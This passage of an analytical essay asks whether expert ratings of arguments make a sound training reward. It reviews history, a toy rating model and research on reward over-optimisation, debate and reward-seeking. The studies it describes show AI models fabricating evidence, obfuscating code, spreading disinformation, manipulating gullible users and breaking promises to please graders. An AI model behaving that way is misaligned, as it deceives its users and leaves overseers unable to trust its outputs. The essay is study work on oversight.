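Four cases meet the conditions well enough to compare, though Ayer's is doubtful on acceptance.

| Argument | Time until the decisive criticism | Who found the flaw | Whether other experts listened | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, 1879 | 11 years | Heawood, a mathematician | Yes, including Kempe | A map on which the method fails |
| Von Neumann, 1932 | 3 years (Hermann) or 34 (Bell) | Hermann, then Bell | To Hermann only in private; widely to Bell | Bohm's working theory and Bell's analysis |
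| Kelvin, 1863 | 32 years | Perry, an engineer | Very little | Radioactive dating, then calculations of convection |
| Ayer, 1946 | 3 years | Church, a logician | Yes | A short logical derivation |

We cannot tell from the table how often experts approve unsound arguments. For that, we would need to know how many arguments experts celebrated in the same period and how many of those held up. Four failures would be a rate of 10% if there were 40 such arguments, but 0.1% if there were 4,000. Nobody has made such a count. These cases are famous partly because they make good stories, in which a neglected critic correctly disputes a great man. Historians have less reason to write about arguments that experts approved and that stayed approved.

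Undetected errors bias the record in the other direction, because a flawed argument joins the list only after someone exposes it. In all four cases, something firmer than informal judgement eventually became available: a map, a working physical theory, the dates of rocks, or a derivation in logic. There may never be a comparable check on an argument about free will. If philosophy has fewer confirmed failures than physics, the reason could be either that philosophers judge better or that nobody can confirm their mistakes.

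A fairer study would choose its arguments before checking whether they held up. Researchers could list every argument that leading textbooks presented as successful in 1950, then ask specialists to classify each as still accepted, refuted or disputed. The results would let researchers estimate what share of accepted arguments were later refuted, although the specialists might make mistakes too, and would probably classify many philosophical arguments as disputed.

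Even so, the cases show that competent people can widely approve of a seriously flawed argument for decades, including in subjects more exact than philosophy. They are also somewhat reassuring, because in each case a trained person found the flaw by examining the argument, and Hermann and Church took only about three years. For von Neumann's and Kelvin's arguments, the slow part was getting enough other experts to look.

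Averaging expert ratings reduces random error, but it also gives little weight to a lone correct objection when the other raters share a mistake. If ten physicists, including Hermann, had rated von Neumann's proof in 1936, nine high marks might easily have outweighed her low one.

### Slow correction and fast training

Scientific communities can tolerate slow correction because readers can stop relying on an argument once a journal publishes a refutation, even thirty years later. Training on expert ratings doesn't naturally leave time for such corrections. A rater may spend fifteen minutes on an argument, and the score can change the system the same day.

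The four delays average 20 years, if von Neumann's case is counted from 1932 to Bell's paper. If flaws of this kind came to light at a steady rate with that average delay, a developer who held back the reward for a year would catch only about 5% of them, and one who waited ten years would catch about 39%.

Those percentages are only illustrative, and the delays for ordinary arguments could be shorter or longer. Flaws in celebrated arguments are presumably harder to spot than most, since the arguments had already survived some scrutiny. But celebrated arguments also attract many readers, some of them eager to prove a famous person wrong, whereas an argument that an AI system writes during training may have only one reader, who grades it quickly.

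If someone later finds a flaw, its effects are also harder to undo in an AI system. Physicists who learned of Bell's criticism could stop citing von Neumann's proof. But a developer who learns that raters overvalued a certain kind of argument has to work out which ratings were affected and retrain the system without them, because its tendency to write such arguments is spread across billions of parameters. By then the developer may have used the system's writing to train later systems.

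## What rewarding expert ratings selects for

Training constantly pushes an AI system to raise its ratings, whereas von Neumann was not trying to exploit his readers. So it matters which qualities raise ratings, and which of those training can produce most easily. A simple model shows how these two factors combine.

### A model of a rating

The model is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for real experts. It divides an expert's rating of an argument into three parts:

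rating = aS + bP + noise

S is the argument's soundness, treated as a matter of degree. P is how persuasive it is for reasons unrelated to soundness, such as fluent prose. S and P are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The weights a and b show how strongly raters respond to S and P. The noise differs between raters and makes up the rest of the rating's variance, which totals 1. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise.

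Two experts' ratings of the same argument share aS + bP but not the noise, so their covariance is a² + b². This is also their correlation, because each rating has a variance of 1. The correlation between a rating and soundness is a. Measuring agreement between experts therefore gives a² + b², but not how much of it comes from soundness.

Two communities could each have raters who correlate at 0.72, roughly the reliability implied by the LMCA benchmark's ceiling. Ratings could depend mostly on soundness in one community (a² = 0.64, b² = 0.08) and mostly on persuasiveness in the other (a² = 0.08, b² = 0.64).

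| | Soundness-led | Persuasion-led |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Correlation between a rating and soundness | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Average soundness of the best-rated of 16 arguments | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| The same, using the average of a very large panel | 1.66 | 0.59 |

The last two rows describe best-of-n selection, in which a system writes n arguments and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. If S, P and the noise follow bell curves, the highest of 16 ratings will average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying that figure by a gives the winner's average soundness, also in standard deviations above the mean. The typical winner in the soundness-led community is sounder than about 92% of arguments, compared with about 69% in the persuasion-led community. The persuasion-led community would have to choose from nearly two million arguments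 to match the soundness that the other community gets from 16.

Adding raters averages out the noise but not P. In the persuasion-led community, a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.96, but its ratings correlate with soundness at only 0.33. Even with infinitely many raters, the correlation would not exceed one third.

### Cheap persuasiveness

Best-of-n selection only picks among arguments that the system has already written, whereas training changes what it writes. Let s and p be the amounts by which training raises the average soundness and persuasiveness of a system's arguments, and suppose it maximises

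as + bp − (c_s s² + c_p p²) / 2

The terms in brackets represent how hard it is for training to find an improvement. Persuasiveness is probably easier to improve than soundness, because a confident tone works on every topic, but checking a premise about tides doesn't help with a premise about embryos.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives s = a/c_s and p = b/c_p. In the soundness-led community, a = 0.8 and b = 0.28. If persuasiveness is ten times easier to increase than soundness (c_s = 1 and c_p = 0.1), the system produces 0.8 of soundness and 2.8 of persuasiveness. Soundness raises its average rating by 0.64 and persuasiveness raises it by 0.78, so more than half of the improvement comes from a quality the raters care little about. In the persuasion-led community, the system would produce 0.28 of soundness and 8 of persuasiveness.

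Training still gives the soundness-led community sounder arguments, but anyone who relied on the ratings would overestimate the improvement. Before training, an argument rated 1.42 higher than another was on average 1.14 sounder. Training raises the average rating by the same 1.42 but raises average soundness by only 0.8.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways this can happen, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

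| Mechanism | How it could affect ratings of arguments |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The top-rated argument owes some of its rating to noise or style |
| Extremal | Training produces unusual arguments, for which ratings no longer track soundness |
| Causal | Sound arguments tend to be long, so the system writes longer ones, which doesn't make them sounder |
| Adversarial | The system deliberately manipulates the raters |

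### Teachers and builders

Economists had already studied this problem in how people are paid. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that incentive pay makes people work harder and also directs their attention among their duties. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own performance rating.

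In most of their analysis, a worker's cost depends on total effort, so work on one task makes every other task more costly. The calculation above leaves this out by giving soundness and persuasiveness separate costs. They could share a cost if, for example, a system has a limited number of words and uses some of them to impress. For the soundness-led community, adding a shared cost of 0.2 × s × p lowers soundness from 0.8 to 0.4 and persuasiveness from 2.8 to 2. Soundness would have stayed at 0.8 if the raters had ignored persuasiveness, so their slight preference for persuasiveness halves the soundness that training produces.

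Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is sometimes best not to reward performance at all. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage, because a bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort away from detail. This assumes that builders will do some careful work without a bonus. A language model may be similar, since it learns to argue somewhat soundly from human writing before anyone rates it. Training on ratings could then make its arguments less sound, and not using the ratings as a reward would be the equivalent of paying a fixed wage. But that would give up any soundness the ratings would have added.

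*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) uses the economist George Baker's method for measuring how far an incentive points in the wrong direction. The distortion is the angle between two arrows, one showing how each kind of effort changes the performance measure and the other showing how it changes what the employer wants. For a developer who wants only soundness, the soundness-led community's angle is about 19° if both kinds of effort are equally hard. If persuasiveness is ten times easier, the angle widens to about 48° (after rescaling so that equal lengths represent equal difficulty), even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

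*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee and must also avoid harming people in the break room. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, go further and argue that distortion is inevitable if an evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter and the system has limited resources and responds to the evaluation. The system will then generally put too little effort into the qualities that the evaluation misses. If raters never look up a cited book, for example, one such quality might be whether the book supports the claim.

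The proof doesn't establish how large the distortion is, and it could be small. Wang and Huang propose predicting it before deployment by comparing how much an evaluation rewards each quality with how much the designers value that quality. Developers can often calculate how a neural network evaluator's score responds to each quality, but they can't do this for a panel of philosophers.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

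AI researchers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its score as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system is optimised too far for such a score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" models. They then optimised answers for the proxy score, by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers, and tracked the gold score.

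The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from what the original system would write, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak.

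The rating model above, with independent bell curves, cannot produce such a fall. In that model, choosing from more arguments always increases average soundness, though more slowly than it increases the ratings. Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own results and attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. The distribution of errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve, but if enormous errors are common enough, higher scores go with worse results among the top-scoring items. For arguments, this could mean that a few are extremely persuasive for bad reasons and that a search through enough arguments will find them.

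More recent experiments show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, using scores from a weaker AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak.

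Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias could not have caused this. A judge that adds 10 extra points to every score raises its curve without changing the shape. The curves can move in opposite directions only if the system is producing more of something that only one judge credits, which is the role P plays in the rating model. The stronger judge's errors might also have changed as the answers did, but the over-credited criteria and the increasingly formulaic answers suggested that the system was taking shortcuts.

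Collecting more ratings helps less and less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows mathematically that how far the system moves from its starting point and how many comparisons the reward model learns from both limit the achievable gain. The second limit grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand to a million raises it by only about 40%. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this pattern, even when random errors reversed about a third of the labels.

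All these experiments used a model in place of the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out the difference between what human labellers choose and what they really want. Their gold model corresponds to the experts' ratings, not to soundness. A developer who trains a reward model on expert ratings therefore faces two gaps, one between the reward model and the experts and another between the experts and the truth. More data narrows only the first gap. In the persuasion-led community, a perfect reward model would reproduce the raters' preference for persuasive arguments.

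### If sound arguments persuade experts

A defender of expert ratings could object that S and P are not independent. Experts spend years learning to respond to good reasons, and people who think clearly often write clearly. Crowd workers in a study by Wachsmuth and colleagues tended to find cogent posts more convincing.

Suppose that S and P correlate at 0.5, and that a and b shrink by the same factor so that two raters' ratings still correlate at 0.72. In the persuasion-led community, the best-rated of 16 arguments then has an average soundness of 1.05 instead of 0.50. In the soundness-led community, the average rises only from 1.41 to 1.45. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also finds that the relationship between a goal and the errors in its measure can be crucial.

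The correlation could also be negative, since honest qualifications can make an argument less exciting. At a correlation of −0.5, the persuasion-led community's best-rated argument would on average be 0.25 less sound than a typical one, so choosing at random would be better.

A positive correlation helps with selection, but whether it helps with training depends on its cause. If soundness itself makes arguments persuasive, with each unit of soundness adding half a unit of persuasiveness, then a system is rewarded more for producing soundness. In the soundness-led community, with separate costs and the original weights, s rises from 0.8 to 0.94, though the system still adds 2.8 of persuasiveness in easier ways. But S and P may be correlated only because able people tend to be good at both reasoning and writing. In that case, teaching a system to write well wouldn't improve its reasoning, and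 s would stay at 0.8. We can't tell these cases apart from ratings of human arguments, because the correlation is the same in both.

### If critics make persuasiveness costly

Another reply is that a critic could help raters by pointing out irrelevant appeals and unsupported claims, making it harder to earn a high rating with them. If this raises c_p from 0.1 to 1, persuasiveness falls from 2.8 to 0.28 and soundness stays at 0.8. With the shared cost included, soundness rises from 0.4 to about 0.78.

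The critic has to make persuasiveness harder to produce relative to soundness. A critic who attacks good and bad arguments equally effectively might make both ten times as hard to produce. The system would then produce 0.08 of soundness and 0.28 of persuasiveness, much less of each but in the same proportion as before. Plausible but mistaken objections, such as the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia proof, would have this effect if raters believed them.

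Stricter checking does seem to help. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model using either a weak or a strong AI judge to decide whether its answers met a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The weak judge's mistakes included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion and giving credit for claims that the answer never made.

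Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026) found that on 78.4% of prompts, judges who saw the answers without the criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The strong judge had made it harder for answers to get credit for criteria they didn't meet, but the criteria still rewarded answers that said more.

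Using a stronger judge may not help for long, either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a fairly small model, given enough training, learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges. The rating model treats c_p, the cost of persuasiveness, as fixed, but in practice it may fall once a system has found a trick that works everywhere.

### What experiments have to measure

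Agreement between raters gives only a² + b². To separate the two weights, experimenters need arguments whose soundness they know and the raters don't. The correlation between ratings and known soundness is a, and b follows from the level of agreement. If raters correlate with one another at 0.72 and with soundness at 0.8, then b² is 0.72 − 0.64, or 0.08. (That b covers everything other than soundness to which the raters respond alike, including a shared mistake.)

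Experimenters also need to train a system on the ratings and measure how much the soundness of its arguments changes, because a and b don't measure how much effort it takes to increase soundness or persuasiveness. In the example where each takes separate effort, the average rating rises by 1.42 and soundness by 0.8. Multiplying the rise in soundness by a, which is also 0.8, gives the 0.64 of the higher rating that comes from soundness. Dividing the remaining 0.78 by b gives a rise of 2.8 in persuasiveness. Repeating the training with a critic would show whether the critic makes only persuasiveness harder to increase, or soundness as well.

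These measurements have to continue throughout training, because Yang and colleagues' system appeared to improve for its first 240 steps. Experimenters should also re-estimate the correlation between ratings and soundness using the trained system's own arguments, particularly the highest-rated ones. A value of a estimated from human essays may no longer hold once a system has learned what the raters like.

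## Experiments in which winning the judge over and being right come apart

Several research groups have used questions with known answers to test whether a judge's approval is a reliable sign that an answer is right. An arguer, either a person or a language model, defends an answer to a judge who doesn't know the right one, and earns a reward if the judge approves. The experimenter then compares how often the judge approved with how often the arguer was right. The most informative measure is usually the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Approval can rise because the arguer is right more often, but a rise in false acceptance means that the arguer's mistakes have become harder to spot.

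### Training a model on people's approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with ordinary training methods in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings or on a reward model that imitates them.

In a reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

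The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. One came from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages. The other came from a reward model trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI systems. In a pilot for the programming task, people mostly judged programs by writing two or three easy tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

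Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the original or the trained model had written them. For the reading task, the team hired 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

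| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. After training with the specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, and their error rate had risen by much more than their approval rate. If the model was right about as often as before, they must have rejected more of its correct answers as well as accepted more of its wrong ones.

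The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence. It once invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator replied that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The original model also made things up, but often irrelevantly, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Training removed these obvious slips without making the answers right. The trained programming model wrote code so tangled that evaluators had to rely on tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its code was laid out more clearly, so evaluators easily found the bug.

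The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, or slightly longer, so they had not become lazier. Most of them got worse at judging answers, including nine of the ten programmers. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, the models' answers improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

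The conditions were hard on both the judges and the reading model, though. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and someone reading at a normal pace could get through perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes. The reading model, a version of Llama 2, was built to take in about 4,000 tokens at once, so it probably couldn't process many of the passages in full. A model that can't find the right answer can do little to win approval except argue better for a guess.

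The programming results also give rough values for the two weights in the rating model of the previous section. Two evaluators' verdicts on a program correlated at 0.63, and an evaluator's verdict correlated with correctness at 0.49. So a² is about 0.24, and b² is about 0.63 − 0.24, or 0.39. More of the agreement between these student programmers came from shared influences unrelated to correctness than from correctness itself, so agreeing could have made them too confident. These figures are only a guide because the verdicts were yes or no, while the model is for continuous scores.

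Later experiments found the same pattern with other audiences, though many used language models to simulate them. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. They found that a model could learn to manipulate gullible users while behaving well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were gullible. A developer who checks a random sample of answers could easily miss the manipulation.

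### Persuading the public

In the largest experiment with real people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models, then measured how far their opinions had moved (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, *Science*, 2025). Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

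The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the most effective instruction was to pack in facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, one version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A model that has to produce twenty facts about housing policy might run out of true ones after twelve and add eight false ones, and the reader might be persuaded by the true ones. Even so, the measure of success did not reward the model for stopping at twelve. The participants were members of the public chatting about politics, with little chance to check the claims. A specialist in housing policy would notice more of the errors, but might not do so when rating an argument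 about the history of physics.

### Two advocates instead of one

Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only from the model whose answer they were judging. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, a second arguer defends the other answer. Debate has done better in most experiments comparing the two.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using human arguers. Their questions came from QuALITY, the collection of long passages that Wen and colleagues also used. The arguers could read the whole passage, but the judges could see only the parts the arguers quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies, and the debates were shorter. When the researchers compared human with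 AI arguers, they found signs that more skilled arguers made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about a passage. Human judges who heard a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the passage or any help. Judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. A more persuasive debater is presumably better at defending either answer, but the debater with the right answer has more evidence in the passage to use. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported in 2024 that training a model to win debates against copies of itself made an AI judge more accurate, whereas training consultants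 to persuade did not.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker AI systems as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Against the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, debate helped on questions about a passage that only the arguers could read, but results were mixed on tasks where everyone had the same information, including mathematics and logic. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in the earlier studies.

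In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues studied judges who already had strong opinions, which makes the problem closer to philosophy. People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it, and overall they were about 10% more accurate with two opposed AI advisers than with one. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7% among sceptics. So adding an opponent reduced the effect of prior belief without removing it, and was least helpful to the judges who started furthest from the truth.

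Having an expert rate a single argument written by an AI system resembles consultancy more than debate. Consultancy is the weaker of the two methods, and unlike in debate, judges may do worse when the arguer is more skilled.

### What the judge could not see

The debate results with human judges depend partly on a passage that the judge can't see. For example, a question might ask why a character left home. One debater says that she was afraid of her brother, and the other says that she wanted to find work. If the story contains the line "she had applied for three posts in the city", the second debater can quote it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, software told the judge whether a quotation appeared in the text. This makes the judge's job much easier, because the honest debater can offer evidence that the judge can trust and that the dishonest debater often can't match.

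In philosophy, the arguer seldom has information that the judge lacks. A philosopher judging an argument about free will has usually read much the same books as the arguer, and there is no hidden text that settles who is right. When raters disagreed about the person born without legs, neither side had a passage to quote as proof. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on tasks without hidden information may therefore be a better guide to philosophy than the 88% result.

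Some conceptual disputes do contain a gap of this kind. A legal argument may cite a case that the rater hasn't read, and an AI safety argument may depend on the details of an experiment. A capable AI system might also have worked through far more objections than the rater has time to consider. An opponent could then point one out to the rater, as Church did with Ayer's definition. Whether debate helps with philosophy probably depends on how many philosophical errors are like Ayer's, easy to confirm once somebody has found them.

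### Choosing the better-reasoned answer

The experiment that comes closest to testing expert judgement of reasoning had no AI arguers. In *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (2022), Marcoci, Webb and colleagues put 233 people in teams of 5 to 21 and gave them problems with known answers, including syllogisms, questions from university admission tests and photographs whose location they had to identify. Each team submitted an answer with a written justification. Raters then saw two justifications for the same problem and chose the better one.

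Marcoci and colleagues counted how often raters preferred the justification with the more accurate answer. Among 218 crowd workers, a majority of three raters preferred it 68% of the time. For six experts, all with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and experience of teaching logic, the figure was 78%. The researchers conclude that experts were substantially better.

Most of that difference seems to come from which problems each group judged. The crowd workers judged seventeen problems, and the experts judged only nine of those. The table shows some of the nine, with the average over all nine.

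| Problem | Share of teams' answers that were correct | Crowd chose the more accurate | Experts chose the more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 83% | 88% |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 64% | 85% |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Updating a probability on new evidence | 7% | 55% | 45% |
| Average of the nine | | 75% | 78% |

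On the same problems, six logic teachers did only about three points better than crowd workers, who had the advantage of majority voting. A single expert may still be much better than a single crowd worker, but these figures don't measure that difference.

The probability problem deserves more attention than its one row suggests. Hardly any team solved it, and the experts chose the more accurate answer slightly less often than chance would predict. On the easier problems, a rater could work out the answer and then prefer whichever team had reached it, without assessing the reasoning much at all. That shortcut fails on hard problems, and it isn't available for a conceptual question. (With so few correct answers, many of the comparisons on the probability problem must have been between two wrong ones, which may also explain the result.)

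The experts also agreed more often than their accuracy would predict. They agreed on 81% of pairs, whereas two raters who were each right 78% of the time and made mistakes independently would agree on about 66%. The agreement and accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because pairs with equally accurate answers counted towards agreement but not accuracy. Still, the experts probably shared some preferences or errors. Both groups favoured larger teams, possibly because those teams reasoned better or wrote more. Experts chose a team of 21 over a team of 5 in 85% of comparisons.

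Experts typically took about 14 seconds over a choice, although they had usually read the justifications before. Their accuracy is impressive for that speed, but nobody had rewarded the teams for pleasing them. Wen and colleagues' models were in a similar position before training, when false acceptance was much lower than it was afterwards.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano described in 2020 how a debater who is right may still be unable to show where the other side went wrong. In *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*, the dishonest player builds an argument so large that both sides can tell it contains a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

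For example, suppose someone claims that a number thousands of digits long is prime, meaning that nothing divides it except 1 and itself. They split the possible divisors into a hundred ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no divisor. If all hundred premises are true, the conclusion follows. But the number is actually the product of two huge primes. Their opponent knows it isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding a divisor, and therefore knows that at least one premise is false. Finding out which one would mean finding a divisor, and for a large enough number no known method could do that in a reasonable time, so if the judge asks where the mistake is, the opponent can only guess.

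Here the judge could run the quick test too, but in an argument about whether an AI system is safe, the opponent may have only a well-founded sense that the conclusion is wrong. If the judge accepts any argument whose flaw nobody can locate, the dishonest player can win, but a judge who rejects any argument that an opponent calls flawed would also reject every long, sound argument. Victorian geologists had much the same difficulty when they were sure that the Earth was older than Kelvin thought but could not say where his argument went wrong. Perry eventually found the bad premise.

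Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way to avoid this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim a person can judge.

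The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. In the example, exactly one of the hundred premises is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each premise a probability of 99% and still deny that all of them are true. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, because it doesn't know which premise is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest player can win with roughly as much computation as a dishonest opponent.

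One of those assumptions is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose an argument depends on a hundred independent steps all being true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the whole argument is about 90% likely to hold. If each is 99% likely, that falls to about 37%. Few people could say which figure fits a premise about consciousness. The honest side would need a sturdier argument, perhaps with fewer steps or with several independent reasons for the same conclusion, and nobody knows how often such arguments exist for philosophical questions. The procedure also ends with a person judging a small claim, so it can't correct a mistaken intuition that the person is certain of.

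### Learning to aim at the grader

Wen and colleagues' models may have become more convincing without representing the people they were convincing, since a model can pick up a persuasive style just because that style scored well. It would be more troubling if a model inferred what its grader likes and acted on it, which researchers call reward-seeking. This differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but does the work honestly because it predicts that a grader would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it. The same would be true of an AI system that leaves out an invented citation only because it expects the rater to look it up.

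Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to do the task and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained each of two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

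In earlier trials, a model that learned only what the grader liked sometimes inferred that users liked it too, so its change of style might have been an attempt to please users. The researchers therefore needed two opposed preferences. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

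Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preferences changed much less. So the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing invented documents.

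Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Share of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

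The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task. It broke its promise less often when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a test of that condition alone, it would have seemed the more trustworthy of the two versions.

The effect may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models' training differed in many ways, so the reason is unclear. Højmark and colleagues also found large differences between models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one measure of style, this training increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but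 only from 2 to 15 in another.

Two recent pieces of theory offer explanations of how training could spread such habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. The paper applies the equation to training by replacing reproductive success with reward. In a toy system where reward depended only on an action's quality, a trait that was correlated with quality became more common, and a trait with a negative correlation became rarer. Training could not produce a trait that no action displayed at the start. So a model may become more confident in tone during training even if its raters don't reward confidence. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, however, persuasiveness can't have increased through a correlation with correctness,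 because correctness hardly rose.

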